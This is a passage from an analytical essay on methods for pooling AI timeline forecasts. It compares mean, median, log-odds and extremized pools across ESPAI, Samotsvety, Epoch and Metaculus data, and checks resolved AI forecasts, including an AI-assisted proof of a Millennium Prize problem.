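Merging accounts for about 24 of the 26 years. Using the median instead of the mean hardly changes the 50% year, but it shrinks the gap between the 20% and 80% years from more than two centuries to 55 years. The merged mean's 80% year of 2280 is a rough estimate, because the FAOL curve has no published point between the 2110s and 2843. It must still be later than the median pool's 80% year, because the merged mean is only at about 65% in 2110.

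Taking the steps in the other order leads to the same conclusion. Adamczewski also plotted the median pools for HLMI and FAOL separately, and notes that their 50% years are very similar to the published 2047 and 2116. The 2073 date is therefore later because FAOL gets half the weight, not because the median researcher is more skeptical than the average one.

That weight reflects Adamczewski's choice to resample. The HLMI question received more answers, so without resampling it would make up 69% of the pool, and the merged mean would reach 50% in about 2060 by the same interpolation. Readers can get exact figures by running tadamcz's public code, which has settings for both the mean and the median.

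The two rules produce quite different forecasts from the same answers. The merged median gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103, while the merged mean gives about 35% by 2048 and about 63% by 2103.

### Why the median starts late and finishes early

The median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it for every milestone that Adamczewski plotted. The first half of this pattern is visible in the raw fixed-years answers, before any curve fitting:

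| Chance of the milestone within | Mean | Median | 15th to 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 18% | 10% | 0–50% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 35% | 30% | 4–75% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 55% | 50% | 10–95% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 6% | 0% | 0–10% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 12% | 2% | 0–30% |
| FAOL, 50 years | 25% | 10% | 0–60% |

The crossing occurs because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. When most respondents give a probability near 0%, people who strongly disagree can only raise the mean, and when most are near 100%, they can only lower it. The same crossing will occur for any milestone that most respondents think unlikely at first and nearly certain in the end.

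For retail salespeople, the answers for 2033 had a long tail of high probabilities. The answers for 2073 had a long tail of low probabilities, with a median of 90% and more than a quarter of respondents answering 100%.

Between the two ends, the gap between the mean and the median depends on how divided people are. If everyone's answer on FAOL were near 0 or near 1, the mean would roughly equal the share of people answering near 1. It would rise gradually as that share grew, while the median would jump from near 0 to near 1 once the share passed one half. Answers on HLMI are less skewed, so its mean and median stay closer together.

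The FAOL median is steep because many individuals have fairly narrow curves at very different dates, and the median discards most of the distance between them. Its steepness therefore doesn't show that researchers are confident about the date. The group of curves near 0 is also partly a product of curve fitting, since the software chose when the curves of people who answered 0% at every horizon would rise. In Adamczewski's plots, the FAOL median has risen above the mean by the year 2200, far beyond any date those respondents were asked about.

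### Log-odds averaging with the extremes cut off

On ESPAI, averaging years fails because a few answers are enormous, and averaging log-odds fails because many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year.

Adamczewski points out that number rounding on computers also biases the log-odds result. A computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. A confident "yes" therefore reaches infinite log-odds at a less extreme probability than a confident "no" does. Better software could fix this, but many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves, and those answers would still have infinite log-odds.

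He winsorized the answers at several levels to make the rule usable. A level of 1:10, for example, replaces everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%. At about that level, the log-odds average roughly matched the plain mean for both HLMI and FAOL. For these answers, taking the plain mean is like averaging log-odds while ignoring how far below 10% or above 90% an answer falls.

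The same happens with the five-expert panel, whose probabilities by 2050 are 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.02. Winsorizing replaces the first with 0.90 and the last with 0.10, which raises the log-odds average from 41% to 46%. The plain mean of the original probabilities is also 46%.

Adamczewski considers winsorizing at 1:10 extreme. ESPAI asked half its respondents for their 10% and 90% years, and he thinks it would be odd to then treat those levels as too extreme to trust. But winsorizing at 1:10 leaves a stated 10% or 90% unchanged. For this fixed-probabilities half, it removes only the parts of each curve that the analyst added beyond the respondent's outermost answers. His objection is stronger for the fixed-years half, where the median respondent gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a cutoff at 10% would multiply that by five.

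He doesn't recommend winsorized log-odds for a headline result, because the winsorizing level is subjective and greatly affects the result. The comparison still helps readers decide whether to trust the plain mean, since many of ESPAI's most extreme probabilities probably come from rounding and gamma tails, and it is right that these have little effect on the mean.

### Extremizing ESPAI

Extremizing the HLMI curve with a factor of 2 squares the odds for every year. The chance by 2031 falls from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 6% (1 to 16), the chance by 2047 stays at 50%, and the chance by 2110 rises from 80% to about 94%. The next table shows how the dates change. The 90% year for the mean comes from a list of surveys by AI Impacts, and the extremized dates are interpolated.

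| HLMI | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 2027 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 2186 |
| Extremized by 2 | 2033 | 2037 | 2047 | 2069 | 2090 |

A reader who sees only "2047" can't tell which of these curves it came from, even though the first gives a one-in-five chance of HLMI by 2031 and the second gives one in seventeen.

Taking the median of the ESPAI answers has about the same effect as extremizing their merged mean by a factor of 2, though the median's effect is somewhat stronger at the late end. The extremized mean reaches 20%, 50% and 80% in roughly 2047, 2071 and 2120, and the median pool reaches them in 2048, 2073 and 2103.

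Extremizing looks like a strong assumption that needs evidence from past forecasts, and no such evidence exists for long-range AI dates. An analyst who would not extremize ESPAI by a factor of 2 has the same reason to hesitate before publishing its median curve as a forecast, even though the median looks like a cautious default. The median is still fine as a description of the middle respondent's view.

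### Eight forecasters and six rules

Samotsvety published every individual forecast, so anyone can recompute the results. In January 2023, eight members each estimated the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They defined AGI as a system that can pass for human in a demanding conversation test against a person with unusually broad knowledge who can consult experts.

| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
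|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Median | 31% | 65% | 80% |
| Mean, one answer trimmed from each end | 31% | 64% | 81% |
| Log-odds average | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Log-odds average, extremized by 2 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Log-odds average of fitted curves (Atkinson) | 28% | 59% | 89% |

The first four rules agree to within about two points. The eight forecasters had discussed the question and ended up fairly close, with chances by 2050 between 44% and 75%. None gave an answer near 0% or 100%, where the rules differ most.

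Recomputing the forecasts also shows whether a change of rule explains a change in the group's forecasts. Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and averaged the log-odds of the rest, which gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In 2023, the group kept every forecast, and the average was a 31% chance by 2030. Applying the 2022 rule to the 2023 answers changes the averages by no more than one percentage point, so the shift toward earlier dates reflects new opinions rather than the new rule.

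Curve fitting affects the results here more than pooling does. Fitting a gamma curve to each forecast before averaging the log-odds, as Atkinson did, raised the chance by 2100 from 82% to 89% and lowered the chance by 2050 from 63% to 59%. One forecaster gave 50% by 2037 and 90% only by 2250. A gamma curve can't combine such an early median with such a long tail, so the fit has to move the median later, shorten the tail, or both. The choice of curve family barely changed ESPAI's pooled curve, but that isn't true in general.

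The fitted pool reaches 50% in 2043, later than six of the eight forecasters' own 50% years. The mean of their stated 50% years is 2041 and the median is 2038. Epoch AI lists 2043 as Samotsvety's median, so a reader could easily mistake it for a date the group chose.

The 90% year is much less stable. Two of the eight gave no 90% year because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90%. They thought some other catastrophe might come first. The published mean of 2164 therefore covers only the other six.

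| Treatment of the two missing 90% years | Pooled 90% year |
|---|---|
| Drop them, take the mean | 2164 |
| Drop them, take the median | 2160 |
| Rank them last, take the median | 2225 |
| Fit gamma curves that rise to 100% | 2104 |

The last of these is the hardest to defend. It gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2104, although the forecasters' average for 2100 was 81%, and it counts two people who doubted that AGI would ever arrive as certain that it will.

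### Epoch's two pools

Epoch AI used different rules for different kinds of forecast. For five quantitative models, it took a weighted average of probabilities. Each model starts from its own assumptions, so the overall chance of transformative AI can be written as

P(TAI by t) = Σ P(assumptions of model i) × P(TAI by t, given those assumptions)

The formula requires that exactly one set of assumptions be true and that each set's weight equal its probability of being true. Epoch's weights are only a proxy for these probabilities, because they are averages of eight staff members' judgments of how much to trust each model.

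It combined five judgment-based forecasts, including those of Metaculus, Samotsvety and the 2022 ESPAI, by taking a weighted average of their log-odds. It argued that each forecast already takes everything into account, so the task is to combine information, and that averaging log-odds is the best practice for doing so.

The choice between pooling log-odds and averaging probabilities hardly affects the judgment-based pool. The published log-odds result is 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Averaging the listed probabilities with the same weights gives 24%, 57% and 85%.

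The models disagree much more. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed from comparisons with brains and evolution, reaches 50% in 2052. Three others, which extrapolate from past research or economic growth, give no more than 21% by 2100. The weighted linear pool reaches 50% in 2089. Cotra's model has a listed weight of 0.50, so a weighted median would depend on how that number was rounded. If the weight is slightly above a half, the median 50% year is Cotra's 2052, but if it is slightly below, the year is 2064, from a model of whole-brain emulation, and the chance by 2050 falls from 47% to 25%.

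Epoch warns that its pooled dates are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. The 90% year, 3022, is the least reliable. The three slow models hold nearly half the weight, so the pooled probability can't reach 90% until their probabilities are also high, and their curves that far out depend largely on extrapolation.

Summarizing a pooled forecast a second time can also change it. For the 2022 ESPAI, AI Impacts lists 2288 as the 90% year for HLMI, while Epoch lists 2148. The gap probably arises because Epoch represented each source by a single gamma curve. An average of hundreds of curves can have a much longer tail than a gamma curve fitted to the early part of that average.

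### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It is meant to respond to large changes in opinion without being sensitive to outliers. It excludes bots by default.

Suppose five forecasters said 2040 a year ago and four said 2032 this week. The plain median is 2040. If recent forecasts count double, the four have 8 of the 13 units of weight, and the weighted median is 2032. Recency weighting makes sense when older forecasts are out of date, as they often are in AI. But the date can also move when different users become active, even if nobody has changed their mind.

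On Metaculus date questions, forecasters draw a whole curve from up to five overlapping distributions and can see it before they submit it, whereas ESPAI's respondents never saw their curves. Many questions also have an open upper bound, so forecasters can leave some probability beyond the last date on the scale. With an open bound, Metaculus's 50% year for AGI is unconditional, like ESPAI's 2047, while LEAP's 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The probability beyond the bound combines "later" with "never", and readers can't separate the two. If the bound is closed, forecasters have to place all their probability inside the range, which pulls the dates earlier.

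Until November 2024, the site also maintained a "Metaculus Prediction". According to the forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, this prediction weighted forecasters by their past performance and extremized the result. On yes-or-no questions that resolved in 2021, it did barely better than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. In the same post's tests, pools of only the 5 to 30 best forecasters almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd.

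### The age of the answers

The ESPAI answers used here date from fall 2023, and the Samotsvety and Epoch figures date from 2022 and early 2023. They can show what each rule does to a fixed set of answers, but they don't describe what experts think now.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its 2025 *FAQ* described the results as coming soon, but they don't appear to be public yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and notes that central estimates on prediction markets had by then moved into the 2030s. For current expert opinion, the LEAP results that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in spring 2026 are a better source, although they concern a different milestone.

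When the 2024 data appear, the comparison with 2023 should use the same rule for both years. Comparing a 2024 median of the merged questions with the 2023 HLMI mean would make the date about 26 years later even if opinions had not changed.

### What to print with a pooled date

Adamczewski advises against reducing a survey to its 50% year. He suggests reporting the 20% and 80% years, along with the range of probabilities given by the middle half of respondents. For automation by 2103, that range is 25% to 100%. The 20% and 80% years show how wide the curve is, and the pooling rules differ most in the width they produce.

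His shortest version is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range holds under only one rule, which the sentence leaves out. Under the mean, the matching range would run from about 2036 to about 2280. A published forecast should state the rule, including the weights on different questions and formats, and give the result under at least one other rule.

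A published timeline should also describe the spread of individual answers, which readers often confuse with the confidence band around the mean curve or the width of the pooled curve. ESPAI's earlier charts shaded a 95% confidence band, which measures how much the mean would vary if AI Impacts repeated the survey with a new sample. With 1,714 answers, that band can't extend more than about 2.4 percentage points either way. The width of the pooled curve is a span of years, such as the time between its 20% and 80% points. A band covering 95% of individual curves would fill almost the whole chart, which is why Adamczewski shows the middle half.

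The last item is the pooled never mass. If the survey didn't ask about it, the publisher should write that, since readers will otherwise assume that the curve's rise to 100% is something the respondents believed. For ESPAI 2023, a summary with all of this fits in a short paragraph:

In a fall 2023 survey, AI researchers answered one of two questions: when machines could do all human tasks, or when they could do all human occupations. With the two questions weighted equally, the median chance is 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The mean chances for those years are about 35% and 63%. The middle half of respondents gave between 1% and 60% for 2048. The survey had no direct question about the chance that this never happens.

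A small panel can even print every answer, as Samotsvety did in a table of eight rows. The reasons two of the 90% years are missing are in the footnotes.

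## What resolved AI forecasts say about the choice of rule

Most evidence on how accurate pooling rules are comes from economics, epidemics and geopolitics, where analysts have many outcomes to learn from. ESPAI's 2023 survey covers only 39 tasks, four occupations and two general milestones. Many of these may take decades to achieve, and a single breakthrough could make several happen sooner.

### Do results from other fields carry over?

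Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", which is also true of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that weighting forecasters by their track records can make pooled forecasts much more accurate, but that extending this to long-horizon questions is an open problem.

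Some findings hold for any subject because they follow from arithmetic. For example, a linear pool's Brier score is lower (better) than the experts' average score by the variance of their probabilities. Settings that analysts fit to past outcomes, such as the share of answers to trim or the factor for extremizing, may not carry over to a new subject, because the best values depend on how much the forecasters know, how much of that knowledge they share, and how often the outliers are right.

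Forecasting skill may not carry over either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, so their record on AI is a fairly direct test. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, the experts did better, though both groups expected too little progress:

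| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

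An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, run from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Weighting forecasters by their geopolitical records would have moved these pooled forecasts in the wrong direction.

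### Error that pooling can cancel

The textbook chapter *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* explains why averaging helps, using two forecasters scored by squared error. The average of their forecasts always scores at least as well as the two forecasters do on average, and the gain is the square of half the distance between their forecasts. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 50. If the forecasts were 20 and 80, averaging reduces the squared error from 900 to 0. If they were 20 and 30, averaging reduces it only from 650 to 625, because both forecasts were too low.

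The general version separates three sources of error. Let x̄ be the average of k experts' forecasts of some quantity, such as a benchmark score or an arrival date, and let T be the true value. Then

E[(x̄ − T)²] = b² + v/k + (1 − 1/k) × c

Here b is the experts' average bias, v is the average variance of their individual errors, and c is the average covariance between two different experts' errors. The formula follows from the mean and variance of the error of the average. The mean is b, and the variance is 1/k² times the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which gives the other two terms.

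Suppose experts date a milestone ten years too late on average, their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 years, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then the squared bias b² is 100, the variance v is 400 and the covariance c is 120.

| Number of experts | Bias | Independent part | Shared part | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 22.4 years |
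| 10 | 100 | 40 | 108 | 15.7 years |
| 250 | 100 | 1.6 | 119.5 | 14.9 years |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 120 | 14.8 years |

ESPAI collected around 250 answers for each task. In this example, surveying 250 experts instead of ten reduces the error by less than a year, and surveying every AI researcher would reduce it by about another two weeks.

Bias persists from one question to the next, so with enough outcomes an analyst could estimate and subtract it. Covariance comes from surprises that affect all the experts together, making their forecasts too late on one question and too early on another, so no fixed correction removes it. A single milestone can't separate the two, since either could lead 250 researchers to forecast it 20 years too late.

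Trimming and medians mostly reduce the independent part of the error, by discarding or ignoring stray answers. They can also change the bias when the answers are skewed, because the mean and median then differ. But no average or median can fall outside the range of the answers, so none of these rules could have produced the right date from a panel whose answers were all too late.

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament for summer 2026, a pool of the ten best AI forecasting bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a pool of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points. Averaging 274 forecasts should cancel independent noise at least as well as averaging ten, so the weaker bots probably shared errors. Among human forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, the whole crowd usually beat pools of its 5 to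 30 best members. Whether to add weaker forecasters therefore depends on whether their errors are independent.

### How pooled AI forecasts have done

The best record for a clearly stated rule comes from AI Digest's survey for 2025. The AI Futures Project pooled the survey's results by taking the median of the forecasters' medians. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of the 421 forecasters, most of whom AI Digest had recruited on X or through its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting values below include o3 where it changed the record.

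| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Pooled forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
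| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The pool was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

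No single change of rule would have fixed these errors. A few people expected public concern to exceed 5%, so the mean would probably have been higher than the median and further from the truth. Upward-skewed answers on revenue would also raise the mean, but that would have moved the forecast closer to the truth.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Extremizing by a factor of 2 would have improved the first two forecasts, but it would have cut the third to 16% and worsened the average score to 0.29.

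The same adjustment would have hurt the Olympiad forecast more, lowering the superforecasters' 2.3% to about 0.06% and raising their log-score penalty from 3.8 to 7.5. The pooled forecast has been on the wrong side of 50% on several AI questions, and extremizing makes such forecasts worse.

Pooling itself clearly helped in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median improved on individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, which individuals failed to do, and no evidence that it beat extending the current trend. This is what the decomposition would predict if the median removed the noise and left the shared error. (The institute's post doesn't state how it combined each group's probabilities for the AI questions.)

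Newer panels' forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers the LEAP wave of late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader commented on the post that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so one more solution would raise the score by almost seven points. Even so, the 2030 forecast was a large miss. Some panelists gave much higher forecasts, including the quarter of superforecasters who predicted at least 60% by 2030, but a median barely reflects them.

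*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, includes his own forecasts. LEAP reports group medians, while the other forecasts in the table each come from one person or one team.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
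| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
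| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the *AI 2027* scenario) | About $65 billion |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The bias therefore depends on the type of question, so a correction fitted to benchmark scores might make forecasts of economic effects worse. It isn't obvious whether HLMI is more like a benchmark score or an economic effect, since its definition includes cost but not adoption.

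### The mathematics milestone

One of ESPAI's 39 tasks has become a test of the survey's forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible for an AI system to take a list of famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". They counted any task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, should it choose to. The averaged curve for the mathematics task reached 50% after 27 years, in 2050.

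The best-known recent result doesn't quite fit the milestone's wording, which excludes further human input. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. But Alpöge steered the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

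Other results may fit the milestone better. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The milestone requires only one solution, and with so many, at least one probably needed no further human input. If so, the milestone was met by October 2026, three years after the survey, and perhaps earlier by ESPAI's feasibility standard.

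A later survey was no more accurate. Todd cites AI Impacts' report on its December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which put the same milestone at about 2054. He describes 2054 as a median estimate, whereas 2050 is a point on an averaged curve, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more doubtful.

A pool's score on this milestone depends on the probability it gave for arrival by 2026, not on its 50% year. For a date that early, a few people with high probabilities pull the mean above the median, so rules that keep those people's weight score better if the milestone arrives early. The table shows this for ten invented respondents. Seven gave the milestone a 0.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, two gave it 5% and one gave it 30%.

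| Rule | Chance by 2026 | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4% | 3.14 | 0.044 | 0.91 |
| Exterior trim, one from each end | 1.6% | 4.12 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| Log-odds average | 1.2% | 4.39 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
| Median | 0.5% | 5.30 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Mean, extremized by 2 | 0.2% | 6.18 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The mean wins easily under the log score, but the rules are nearly tied under the Brier score. A forecast of 50% would have had a log score of 0.69, beating the mean by 2.45, while the mean beat the median by only 2.16. The error that most of the panel shared therefore affected the score more than the choice of rule did.

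### What the open data can show

ESPAI's published results give the 50% year for this milestone, not the pooled chance by 2026. The anonymized answers can supply limits on that chance, but only for the half of the respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format. Let s₁₀, s₅₀ and s₉₀ be the shares of these people whose 10%, 50% and 90% years fell within three years of the survey. Then the mean probability by 2026 lies between

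0.1 s₁₀ + 0.4 s₅₀ + 0.4 s₉₀  (lower limit)

0.1 + 0.4 s₁₀ + 0.4 s₅₀ + 0.1 s₉₀  (upper limit)

The lower limit assumes that each person's curve stays at the last level it reached, and the upper limit assumes that it has risen almost to the next one. For example, if 20% of people gave a 10% year that early, 2% gave a 50% year and nobody gave a 90% year, the mean would be between 3% and 19%, and its log score between 3.6 and 1.7. The median would be below 10%, possibly very close to zero, so its log score would have no upper limit.

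The earliest date in the fixed-years format is 10 years out, so all we know from those answers about a person's probability for year 3 is that it can't exceed their probability for year 10. Any exact score for this half of the data therefore depends mostly on the lower tail of the fitted gamma curves. An analyst comparing pooling rules should score the two formats separately and repeat the calculation with another family of curves.

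Scoring the forecasts by CRPS with a cutoff at the present would be misleading. The milestone went unreached for nearly all of the three years being scored, so for now the score would reward curves that gave an early arrival almost no chance. A log score for "by the end of 2026" avoids this problem, but the analyst would be choosing that date already knowing that the event had happened. The same test for the end of 2025 would have favored the median.

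### How many observations is this?

The early arrivals are weaker evidence for the mean, or for any other rule that gives weight to early dates, than they seem, because the misses share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held, which made his FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts too low and presumably affected much of the LEAP panel in the same way.

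If the errors on n milestones have equal variances and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The 39 ESPAI tasks are equivalent to about two independent tasks if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5, and to about eight if it is 0.1. Adding more milestones can never raise this number above 1/ρ. Nobody knows the correlation for AI milestones, but the mathematical ones must be closely related, so it would be a mistake to count FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems as three separate confirmations.

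With the ten invented respondents, the mean scores 2.16 better than the median if the milestone arrives within three years and 0.039 worse if it doesn't. One early arrival therefore offsets about 55 failures to arrive, and the mean is the better rule only if milestones that get such answers arrive within three years more than once in 56 tries. A single arrival can't show whether the frequency is that high, especially when the analyst chose it because it was famous. A fair test has to score all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which the pooled forecast put 17 years away.

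Resolved forecasts have not always underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at ESPAI's 2016 survey after about six years and concluded that its experts had, overall, been "just right" about the pace of progress. An analyst choosing a rule then would have had no reason to favor early dates. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament also overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

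Some AI forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, underestimated revenue but overestimated most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. The estimate depends on how they pool the predictions. Combining categories of predictions gave 58% to 66%, while combining the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

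Weighting forecasters in the survey for 2025 or the 2022 tournament by their short-run accuracy would also give no clear reason to move a forecast of HLMI or catastrophe in either direction. In the survey, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks.

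Analysts would get more useful evidence by fixing their rules before the outcomes are known and then scoring them on every question. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the superforecasters' log score will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09.
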